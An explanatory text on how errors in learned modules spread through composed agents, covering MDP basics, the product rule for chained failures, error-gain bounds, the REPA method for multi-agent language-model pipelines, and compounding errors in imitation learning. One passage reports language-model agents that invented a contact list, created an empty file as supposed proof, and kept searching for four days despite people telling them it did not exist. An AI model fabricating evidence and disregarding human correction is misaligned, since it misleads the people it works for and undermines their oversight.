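# How errors in learned modules affect a composed agent, and how such agents are made and measured robust

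## Composed policies and the ways a module can be wrong

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them over time. Many agents consist of several parts, some written by hand and others trained on data or by trial and error. A robot that fetches things may have one program that finds objects in camera images, a second that plans a path and a third that drives the wheels. A software agent may consist of several language models that send one another text. Engineers can make mistakes in the trained parts less frequent but can seldom eliminate them, so they need to know how a mistake in one part affects the rest of the agent. Later parts may not use the wrong output at all, may carry the error unchanged into the agent's behaviour, or may turn a small error into a large one. Work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, robotics and the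 older engineering discipline of fault-tolerant computing.

### Reward, return and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and after each one receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook section *Decision Processes* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. In the section's example, Sam decides every weekend whether to party or relax. When healthy, Sam gets a reward of 10 for partying and 7 for relaxing, but partying brings a 30% chance of falling sick, compared with 5% for relaxing.

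A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards into a return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 6.4 to the return. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For Sam, with γ = 0.8 and the best policy, partying while healthy has a value of 35.71 and relaxing has a value of 35.10, so partying is slightly better when healthy.

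An agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process when it receives only ambiguous or noisy observations of the state. The same is true of any part of an agent that depends on a fallible detector.

### Modules and their connections

A module is a separately identifiable part of an agent, learned or hand-written, with its own input and output. The interface between two modules is the signal one passes to the other, such as a label, a value estimate, a subgoal or a message. The composed policy is the rule for choosing actions that results from connecting several modules. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition of modularity, which requires that each mechanism can be modified independently of the others. An agent with clearly separate parts can fail to meet this requirement,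 for instance if its planner has learned to allow for the tendencies of one particular detector.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, count as environment whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily. They also allow one robot to contain several agents, with a higher agent's decisions forming part of the states that a lower one faces. For a planner, then, the detector is part of the environment, and a misread label is much like any other environmental noise. The mathematics of noisy environments therefore also applies to noisy modules, with the practical difference that engineers can retrain a detector.

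The numerical examples throughout use a hypothetical delivery robot that collects parcels from a shelf and carries them between hospital buildings, partly outdoors. The rates in the table are invented, and each describes a module tested alone on correct input.

| Module | Input | Output | Right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Camera image | Labels, positions, widths of gaps | 95% of cases |
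| Route planner | Detector's output and a map | A route | 98% of cases |
| Motion controller | The route | Wheel speeds | 97% of cases |
| Grasping skill | Camera image at the shelf | Arm movements until the gripper holds the parcel | 90% of cases |

The robot receives +10 for a delivery and −10 if it gets stuck and a person has to free it, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, delivering in three steps through a short corridor gives a return of 8.1, and delivering in five steps by the long way round gives 6.56.

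The first three modules run in series, each using the output of the one before, as do language-model agents that pass messages down a pipeline. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how an error propagates along such a chain. The error arises inside component A, reaches the interface where A serves B, and then becomes an external fault for B. B's error gain is the factor by which B enlarges or shrinks the error.

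Modules can also propose actions side by side, under an arbiter. Suppose the robot has a second planner for crowded visiting hours. Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, set out two kinds of arbiter, which they call a selector. Hard selection hands each step to exactly one module. Soft selection blends them:

π(a|s) = w₁(s)π₁(a|s) + w₂(s)π₂(a|s) + …

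where πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that module i assigns to action a in state s, and the weights wᵢ(s) come from the arbiter and add up to 1.

A third arrangement runs modules one after another. Once the robot has parked at the shelf, the grasping skill takes over, a switch called the handover. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outgoing skill may leave the robot in a state from which the incoming one cannot succeed. The interface here is the physical situation, which makes errors harder to undo. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (2026) simulates faults that illustrate this. Incomplete navigation leaves the robot short of the place where it has to act, so it must drive further. A dropped placement leaves the object beside its destination, so the robot must find it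 and pick it up again before trying again.

Lastly, several redundant modules can do the same job, with their outputs compared or put to a vote. Avižienis and colleagues observe that identical copies protect against hardware faults that occur independently, whereas reproducible design faults call for separately designed versions. Two copies of one trained network will normally make the same mistake on the same image, and voting cannot remove this common-cause error.

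### Noise, bias, fault and attack

For a module with a numerical output, write

output = y + b + n

where y is the correct value, b is the same at every use, and n varies from one use to the next and averages zero. The term n is module noise and b is constant bias. If a gap is 80 cm wide and the detector gives 78, 83 and 79, the scatter is noise; if it gives 75 every time, it has a bias of −5 cm. Averaging a hundred independent readings makes the typical noise ten times smaller and leaves the bias exactly as it was. With labels in place of numbers, noise is a label that flips between looks at the same object, and bias is a steady lean towards one label.

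A module fault is a lasting or gross failure, in which the output is missing, stuck, uninformative or consistently wrong. Faults and biases differ in degree, so someone has to set a tolerance that separates them. For example, a consistent error of five centimetres is a bias, while a detector that labels every person as a parcel has a fault.

An adversarial perturbation is an error that an opponent, usually an algorithm in research, chooses within some size limit to lower the agent's return. The same 2 cm error can be noise or an attack, depending on whether an opponent chose it. An opponent can aim every time for decisive moments, which noise hits only by chance.

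Real modules can fit more than one of these definitions. For example, a detector might be perfect in clear weather but miss every parcel in fog, at a site with fog one day in twenty. Over a year its misses look like noise, and it has the same 95% accuracy as a detector that misses one parcel in twenty at random. But if the robot looks twice, the detector with random, independent misses fails both times in one case in 400, while the detector that fails in fog does so in one case in 20, because the second look fails whenever the first does. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this second detector has a module fault that is dormant until fog activates it. Someone who learned of this fault could use it to attack the robot by ordering deliveries only in fog.

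A module's output can also be correct but late. A detector may locate a trolley perfectly but deliver the position half a second late. The error is zero if the trolley is standing still, but at one metre per second it will have moved 50 cm from the reported position. Avižienis and colleagues class this as a timing failure rather than a content failure. A test on stored images would miss the error, which arises only at the interface, when the planner uses the value. The error acts as a constant bias if trolleys always roll in the same direction at the same speed, but looks like noise if their movements vary.

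Noise, bias and faults can all produce confident wrong answers, so a confident wrong answer is not a fifth kind of error. But confidence affects whether anything downstream can detect the error. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures. Unsignalled failures were common in the robot programs that *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) examined. Misplaced objects made up 49% of all failures, and in 93% of those cases the program finished without an error. When the task was hanging up tools, by contrast, 45% of failures were refusals by the planner, which come with a message that another module could respond to. A module may pass on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible answers, instead of a single guess, but a belief can also be confident and wrong.

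A module whose output is uniformly random, such as a detector that names an object at random on each look, counts as faulty. Its output varies from use to use, which fits the wording for noise, but it carries no information about the input, so averaging can't recover any. Wolf and Musolesi tested a similar case, which they called random modules, where each module assigned equal probability to every action. The output of such a module never changes, and randomness enters only when the agent draws an action from it. On a small grid-world task in which the agent must avoid lava, they trained agents with five of these modules added to the useful ones. With the same faulty modules, the final reward fell from 0.86 to 0.01 under a hard arbiter but stayed at 0.90 under a soft one, so the difference came from how the modules were connected.

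### What an error costs

A module's error is the distance between its output and the correct one. The error's effect is the resulting change in the agent's return, and the size of the error can be a poor guide to the size of its effect. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never cause a failure. First, the system's structure may contain redundancy, sometimes by accident. Second, the system may never need the incorrect part of its state, or may overwrite it before it causes a failure.

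A policy that picks the best action responds only to the order of the options, so a small error can do more harm than a large one. If a module that estimates Sam's action values puts both of them 100 too high, he still parties when healthy. If it puts only the value of partying 0.7 too low, an error of 2%, the order reverses and he relaxes instead. If that happens once, through noise, he loses 0.61 of expected return. If the bias is constant, he relaxes every healthy weekend, and the same equations give his healthy state a value of 32.8 instead of 35.7, a loss of about 2.9.

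Both losses are modest because a small error in a value estimate can only reverse the ranking of options that were nearly equal. Near a physical threshold, a small error can cause a large loss. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 cm wide and its planner takes the short corridor whenever the detector reports a gap of at least 60 cm. If the detector reports a 150 cm gap as 100 cm, it is off by half a metre, but the robot still drives through as before for a return of 8.1. An error of only 2 cm, with a 59 cm gap reported as 61 cm, sends the robot into a corridor where it gets stuck at the second step. Its return is then −9, instead of the 6.56 it would have received by going the long way.

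A count of failures is therefore a poor guide to how often each module is wrong. *TiPToP* (2026), a modular robot system for rearranging objects, failed in 55 of 173 trials. Its developers traced 31 of these failures to grasping, 13 to the module that completes the shapes of partly seen objects, 6 to the vision-language model that detects objects and 5 to the planner. Few end-to-end policies would allow such an audit. But the audit covers only failed trials, so it includes the six detection errors that caused failures and misses any that were harmless. Gigliotti and colleagues similarly criticize success counts on long tasks, which mix the quality of the skills with that of the handovers and of the layer that chooses between skills.

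### Robustness, and the question about the whole

A composed agent's robustness is how well it maintains its return when its modules err in some stated way. The usual formal definition is based on the worst case. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes robust reinforcement learning as the search for the policy π that maximises the smallest value of J(π, δ), where J is the expected return and δ ranges over a set of permitted disturbances. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same after training. The survey says that it "assumes environmental determinism", which is too strong, because ordinary reinforcement learning allows for chance events such as Sam's 30% chance of illness.

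*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lists observations, dynamics, actions and rewards as places where the disturbance can enter. A detector's error affects observations, and a motion controller's error affects actions. A bad route from the planner is harder to classify, because it is the planner's action but also an observation for the next module. Most work on robust reinforcement learning treats the agent as a single block, so its results need some adapting before they apply to the modules inside a composed agent.

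High average performance is different from robustness. Suppose agent A has a return of 8 when its modules are intact and 2 when its detector has a fault, while agent B has returns of 7 and 6. If faults occur in 5% of episodes, A averages 7.70 and B averages 6.95. A is better on average but much less robust, and which one a hospital should buy depends on what a return of 2 means there. Generalisation is also different from robustness, because it concerns new tasks or places without introduced faults. *OK-Robot* (2024), an earlier modular robot for picking up and dropping off objects, underwent 171 trials in 10 homes that were new to it, which mainly tests generalisation. The two overlap, because a detector is also likely to make errors in an unfamiliar, cluttered room.

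The following chapters address what engineers can infer about an agent from what they know of its parts. For the delivery robot, multiplying the four rates in the table gives an 81% chance that all four modules are right, assuming their errors are independent. If the errors never coincide, all four are right in 80% of deliveries, and if they coincide as much as possible, in 90%. The true delivery rate may be higher than the rate at which all four modules are right, since some errors are harmless and the robot can try a failed grasp again. It may also be lower, because every module can be right by its own test while the robot parks where its arm cannot reach the shelf.

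## How an error passes along a chain of modules

The usual first estimate of a chain's success rate is the product of its stages' success rates, which gave 81% for the delivery robot. If each of n stages succeeds with probability p, the estimate is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, this is about 60% for ten stages and about 8% for fifty.

This product rule has three premises: the stages err independently of one another, any single error ruins the final result, and no later stage corrects an earlier one. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives the same rule for a chain of language-model agents under attack. If each of d agents returns a wrong result with probability V, then

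chain failure rate = 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ

which is 0.40 for V = 0.05 and d = 10. Maloyan also gives a weaker version, which keeps independence but otherwise assumes only that the chain is right whenever every agent is right. The formula is then an upper bound on the failure rate, and Maloyan calls it coarse and "not a universal law for arbitrary agent chains". Even the weaker assumption can fail, as when the robot parks out of reach of the shelf, and the true failure rate can then exceed the bound.

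When errors are rare, the formula is close to d times V. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this to show that a group of n agents with independent subtasks fails at most n times as often as one agent alone. The paper compares this bound with a reported "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work without coordination. A ratio of failure rates can be 17.2 only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes two quantities with this name. One is the ratio of error rates, which was about 1.1 to 1.3, and the other measures the extra computation that coordination failures cause.

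### Dropping the premises

In the earlier example of ten stages that are each right 95% of the time, the chain is right in only 50% of cases if the stages' errors never coincide, and in 95% if they always coincide. Real stages often fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose nine deliveries in ten take place in clear weather, when each stage is right 99% of the time, and one in ten takes place in fog, when each is right 59% of the time. Each stage still averages 95%, but the chain succeeds in 81% of deliveries instead of the 60% the product rule predicts, because many of the errors occur in the same few deliveries. Maloyan expects a similar effect among models of one family, which often share biases, but adds that with three or more agents, pairwise correlations alone do not show whether the true rate is above or below the rule's prediction. Errors with a common cause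 can thus make a chain fail less often than the product rule predicts, but voting among redundant modules does not correct them.

The premise that every error is fatal is easier to test. If each of ten stages had a 5% error rate but only half of the errors were fatal, the chain would succeed 0.975¹⁰ of the time, or 78%. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) used fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting one module's output. The experimenters ran each task twice, once untouched and once with a wrong but correctly formatted argument in the agent's first tool call (its request to an outside program). The failure rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The paper's counts imply that a little over half of the runs that succeeded untouched failed with the wrong argument. Chance accounts for some of these, since in 47 pairs only the untouched run failed. In 157 of the 286 pairs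 where only the run with the wrong argument failed, the agent never repeated the call with the correct one.

Later correction changes the arithmetic most. Let h be the chance that a stage spoils a right input and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If a share q of the inputs to a stage is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)h

With h = 0.05 and no repair, the product rule applies, and 40% of results are wrong after ten stages. With r = 0.3 and the same h, 14% are wrong after ten stages, and the share never rises above h/(h + r), or 14.3%, however long the chain is.

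Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured repair and harm in a real pipeline. Three language models answer a multiple-choice question in turn. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after reading the planner's proposal, and a critic reviews the result. All three receive the question itself. Barrak put GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro into these roles in eight combinations and compared every intermediate answer with the key. The planners' error rates varied widely:

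| Planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | LogiQA (logic) | PythonIO (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 28.6% | 11.0% |

If every planner error made the final answer wrong, a pipeline with GPT-4o as planner could score at most about 60% on AGIEval. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, it scored 90.9%. But Gemini alone scores 92.4% on these questions, so the critic may have solved them from scratch.

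Barrak reports that Claude had the highest repair rate among executors, at 10.0%, compared with 2.3% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Gemini. Harm rates were below 2% in every role. The paper describes these rates as aggregated over all experiments, but they match whole-number counts out of all AGIEval questions, including those the previous stage got right. Claude's 10.0% is 79 of 789. The planners ahead of it made roughly 160 errors on those questions, so Claude repaired about half of the errors it received. By the same calculation, Gemini repaired about one in seven and GPT-4o about one in twelve. Claude also had more errors to repair, because one of its three planners was GPT-4o.

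Barrak's main claim is that structured handovers between stages, with a record of each answer, raise accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%, was on PythonIO with Claude in all three roles. But Claude's answers as planner were right 96.1% of the time before any handover, while Claude alone scored 53.5%. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from a difference in the prompt or the answer format.

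A stage can also notice an error without correcting it. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) gave a pipeline of three calls to the model GLM-5.2 incomplete, compressed or conflicting evidence on 60 cases based on consumer complaints. The audit stage flagged the damaged evidence whenever its output was in the required format, but the later escalation stage recovered none of the cases. These results depend on labels from the model's own output and on a single run. The finding is still plausible, because a stage can't restore missing evidence without another source.

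In a strict pipeline, each stage after the first receives only its predecessor's output. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) injected one fault at the first stage of such pipelines and measured retention, which is performance with the fault divided by performance without it. Retention was 0.23, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.67 on four models. Under the product rule, retention would have been zero, so later stages made some corrections even in a strict pipeline. A later chapter examines how much more they can correct when they can see the original problem.

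### When errors have a size

The product rule treats each output as right or wrong. A distance or a speed can be slightly wrong, and then the error gain matters. Suppose a module m should receive x but receives x′, and the right output for x is y. The output error then has two parts:

|m(x′) − y| ≤ |m(x′) − m(x)| + |m(x) − y|

The first part is the effect of the wrong input. If the module never enlarges a difference between inputs by more than a factor L, this part is at most L times the input error. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. The second part is the error the module makes on correct input, which is at most some ε. For module i in a chain, with eᵢ for the error in its output, this gives

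eᵢ ≤ Lᵢeᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

Starting from a correct input and applying the rule three times gives

e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁

In a chain of any length, each module's own error is multiplied by the gains of all the modules after it, and the bound is the sum of these products. The next table gives the bound when every module has ε = 0.1 and all gains are equal.

| Gain of each module | Bound after 3 modules | Bound after 10 modules |
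|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 102.3 |

The bound levels off when the gain is below 1, at 0.2 in this example, but roughly doubles with every added module when the gain is 2. A similar recursion describes an agent that acts repeatedly, except that its actions also change what it observes next.

Ordinary calculations can have high gains. Suppose the delivery robot's planner uses two position readings, taken half a second apart, to predict where a trolley will be in two seconds. If the later reading is 2 cm too far forward, the estimated speed is 4 cm per second too high and the predicted position is 2 + (2 × 4) = 10 cm too far forward, a gain of 5. But a controller that averages four waypoints has a gain of 0.25 for an error in one of them.

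The bound assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, as constant biases might. Independent noise partly cancels. With a gain of exactly 1 and noise of typical size 0.1 in each of three modules, the final noise is typically √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17, compared with the bound of 0.3. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) makes similar assumptions for chains with a gain of at most 1 and predicts that averaging four independent outputs at each step halves the error. The paper notes that shared biases or sharply branching rules would change this prediction.

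An input can also reach a module by more than one route. Maloyan treats a language model that receives a query together with documents which a retriever has found for that query. A change in the query affects the answer directly and through the documents, so the gain of the whole is at most

(retriever's gain × model's gain for documents) + model's gain for the query

With values of 3, 0.5 and 1, this comes to 2.5. If agents exchange messages in rounds, an error can also return to its source. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with a transmission rate β, a correction rate δ and the spectral radius ρ of the communication network, which measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. Errors grow at first if βρ is greater than δ. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so an error can grow as it moves along the chain but cannot return to an earlier point.

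### Thresholds and choices

No finite gain describes a module that applies a threshold. The delivery robot's planner, for example, has a 60 cm limit for the short corridor. Readings of 59.9 and 60.1 cm produce routes that differ by many metres, and so do readings of 59.99 and 60.01 cm, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit near the threshold. Away from the threshold, the gain is zero because a small error doesn't change the route.

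For such a module, it makes more sense to multiply the chance of crossing the threshold by the loss from crossing it. Suppose the true gap is 59 cm and the detector's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The detector reports 60 cm or more in 31% of cases, and each time the return falls from 6.56 to −9, so the expected loss is about 4.8. If the true gap is 50 cm, the same noise pushes the reading to 60 cm or more less than once in a million readings.

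Argmax, which picks the option with the highest estimated value, also makes the output jump, but the loss is bounded. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This bound applies only when the module compares values. It doesn't cover a rule that picks a route from a gap width, because that rule ignores how much worse the wrong route would be.

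Language models make a choice of this kind each time they generate a token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected hardware faults into a Phi model at different steps as it generated answers. Faults at most steps hardly changed accuracy, but faults at two steps lowered it by up to 10%. This is roughly what one would expect if many choices are clear and a few are close.

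### Measuring gains in language-model pipelines

Maloyan considers it generally impossible to calculate a neural network's gain exactly, and proposes estimating it from pairs of similar inputs. The estimate is the largest ratio of output difference to input difference in the sample. It may be lower than the true gain, so it is not a guaranteed upper limit on how much the network amplifies errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, estimate typical responses instead of worst cases. Their method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), measures how each agent in a workflow responds to errors and combines the measurements to predict the change in the final output.

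The experimenters first run each question twice with the same model and workflow, corrupting a piece of text in one run, for instance by changing a date. Every call to an agent counts as a separate node, so several rounds of feedback become a longer graph without loops. A language model acting as observer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares the two runs and gives the change in each node's input and output a score from 0 to 1 on each of four channels: factual errors, hallucination (invented content), faithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task.

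The next step is to fit two matrices for each node:

input change = A × (changes arriving from the source and from earlier nodes)

output change = M × input change

The input-assembly matrix A describes how much of the arriving change ends up in the text the agent receives, and the response matrix M describes what the agent does with it. M is a four-by-four matrix, so it can record, for example, that factual errors in the input tend to come with irrelevant material in the output. Yu and colleagues fit A and M separately by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. They allow no negative entries, so an agent that corrects errors has small entries in M.

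To predict a new case, REPA starts from the measured change at the source and follows the workflow, feeding each node's predicted output into the next. This is equivalent to summing the contributions of all paths from the source to the final answer, each of which is a product of matrices. It is the matrix form of the sum of gains above, with estimated averages in place of guaranteed limits. In an invented example with one channel and three agents in a row, each agent passes on half of its input change, and 0.8 of an agent's output change reaches the next agent's input. A source change of 0.6 then produces output changes of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.048 at the three agents. If the third agent also reads the first agent's output, with a weight of 0.5, the final change is 0.123, more than twice as large.

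Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. The six workflows were a sequential chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, feedback over several rounds, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. On questions not used for fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for a direct regression from source change to final change. Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions put the conditions in the right order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted amounts were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 to 0.26 of direct regression.

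Some of REPA's advantage may come from treating each point where an error can enter a workflow separately, whereas the direct regression pools them. The entry point had a large effect on accuracy. When every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, accuracy averaged over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The effect of the shared error also varied by workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback workflow.

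Yu and colleagues also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings. Seven settings are subject areas such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, and the other three come from existing sets of questions that require facts from several documents. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 across the settings but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 and the average error was 0.39, so REPA ordered the conditions well but estimated the amounts poorly.

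REPA predicts changes in content rather than the probability of failure. An answer can stay right after a large change or become wrong after a one-word change. The method also depends on which language model serves as the observer. Yu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's scores with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, without human judges. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. The prediction experiments used an older scoring procedure, which told the observer about the injected error and asked it not to treat that information as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the later comparison between models does not validate those older scores.

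The recovery experiments are easier to interpret because they measure final accuracy. Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents by replacing their instructions, then let each repair method restore one agent's original instructions. REPA chooses which agent to restore by taking each agent's decline in performance and subtracting the part explained by declines in agents upstream of it. Accuracy was about 17% with the disabled agents, 31% after REPA's repair and 32% in the intact system. In a separate test, REPA found the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looks only at local changes. However, REPA needs a record of a healthy run on the same question, which a system in use would seldom have. REPA also relies on a separately fitted model, so its success doesn't confirm the four-channel model's predictions.

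Giving retrieved documents to a single agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. All the agents were Qwen models, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to other model families or to workflows that mix families.

### Early and late errors

The gains determine whether an early error does more harm than a late one. In the chain of three modules with gain 2, an error of 0.1 in the first module adds 0.4 to the bound, while the same error in the last module adds 0.1. With gain 0.5, the first module's error adds only 0.025, so the error in the last module does more harm. Under the product rule, an error's position makes no difference.

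Barrak concludes that the great majority of unrecovered failures begin with the planner, but this result comes partly from how the study attributes failures. It attributes a failure to the critic if the critic changed the executor's right answer to a wrong one, to the executor if the executor changed the planner's right answer to a wrong one and the critic did not repair the error, and to the planner in every other case. Questions so hard that each model would miss them alone therefore count as planner failures. A better test would give the executor a wrong plan for questions it answers correctly by itself.

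Fault injection avoids this problem. *Not All Errors Are Equal* injected faults at generation steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on mathematics and programming tasks, and the model recovered less often from the early ones. The paper attributes this to early tokens often setting the direction of the reasoning, while later ones refine it. These were hardware faults within a single model, so the result may not hold for errors that pass between modules.

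Early errors can do particular harm when later modules treat them as evidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes four language-model agents organising an event in 2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name in a shared folder, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

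*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to the point where the fault entered. In ten of them, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents that answered never received the real question. Faults entered more often during planning or execution than at the very start. For 88 runs, people had already labelled a decisive error. Where the study placed the origin later than the label, the labelled step was usually a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different, uncorrected fault led to the failure.

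## How errors build up over time and from skill to skill

A chain of modules handles each input once, but a robot's controller runs at every time step, and its last action affects what it sees next. Suppose the delivery robot learned to steer from recordings of a human driver who always kept to the middle of the corridor. If the controller steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the corridor from closer to the wall than any image in the recordings. The controller is now more likely to make another mistake, which may take the robot even closer to the wall. A test on the recordings would not reveal the problem, because they contain only views from the middle.

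### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation as a separate example and trains the policy to give the action the expert took. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, objected that this method assumes training and test data come from the same source, even though a learned policy influences the situations it will later face. They showed that errors can therefore compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

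The argument has four premises:

1. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1.
2. In the situations that the expert gets into, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the steps.
3. Until its first wrong action, the policy stays in situations of that kind.
4. After its first wrong action, the policy may do arbitrarily badly, so every step from then on may cost 1.

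The second and third premises limit the chance of at least one wrong action to Tε. The fourth premise implies that the first wrong action can spoil at most T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound T²ε is 10 steps lost. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, even if an error spoils every remaining step, because many errors come late. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected loss would be Tε, or 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40 but raises Tε only to 0.2.

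*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* gives a similar bound for discounted returns. In this 2019 paper, the expected returns of the expert and the clone differ by at most

2RD/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. D is the average total variation distance between the two policies in the expert's states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions. The discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ), so this quantity takes the place of T. It equals 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. With R = 1 and D = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 in the first case and 20 in the second.

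More demonstrations reduce ε, but long tasks need a lot of them. For experts who always take the same action in the same state, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the loss of behaviour cloning by a constant times |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states, H the number of steps and N the number of demonstrations. The ratio |S|/N corresponds to ε because it bounds, up to a constant, the chance of meeting a state that no demonstration visited at that step. A task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound.

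The fourth premise is often too pessimistic. A robot that drifts a few centimetres left loses almost nothing if the demonstrations include drives that started near the wall, because the policy has learned from them to steer back. Some physical systems correct small deviations by themselves, as a ball rolling along a gutter does. The quadratic bound also doesn't apply if the loss over the whole task is at most 1, for instance because all that counts is whether the parcel arrives. A first error then adds at most 1 to the total loss, however early it comes, so the expected loss is at most Tε.

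### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm that collects training data in the situations the learner gets itself into. The algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), repeats three steps. First, a mixture of expert and learner controls the robot, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes as

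πₜ = βₜπ* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ

where π* is the expert, π̂ₜ is the current learner and βₜ is the expert's share of control in round t. Second, the expert labels every state visited with the action it would have taken there. Third, the algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next learner on the whole collection. In the corridor, the human driver would look at images taken near the wall and supply the steering command that leads back to the middle.

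Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, each step adds at most uε, and the total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1 if a mistake adds one step and 0.5 if it takes five steps to undo. If a wrong turn sends the robot down a staircase, u may be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. DAgger's bound is therefore of order Tε only when mistakes are recoverable.

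The two bounds also differ in that ε is measured in the expert's states for behaviour cloning but in the learner's states for DAgger, which may be more varied and harder. If the controller is wrong in 0.1% of situations on the recordings but 1% on its own drives, the DAgger bound with u = 1 is 1, not 0.1, which is still a tenth of the quadratic bound. Ross and colleagues' guarantee concerns performance on the observations the policy itself brings about, and it depends on further assumptions about the learning problem.

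Ross and colleagues trained one policy to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and another to play Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. DAgger did better than earlier methods in both games. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that being able to query the expert during training does not improve the best achievable worst-case loss. The two results are compatible because the worst cases can include tasks where the policy cannot recover from a mistake.

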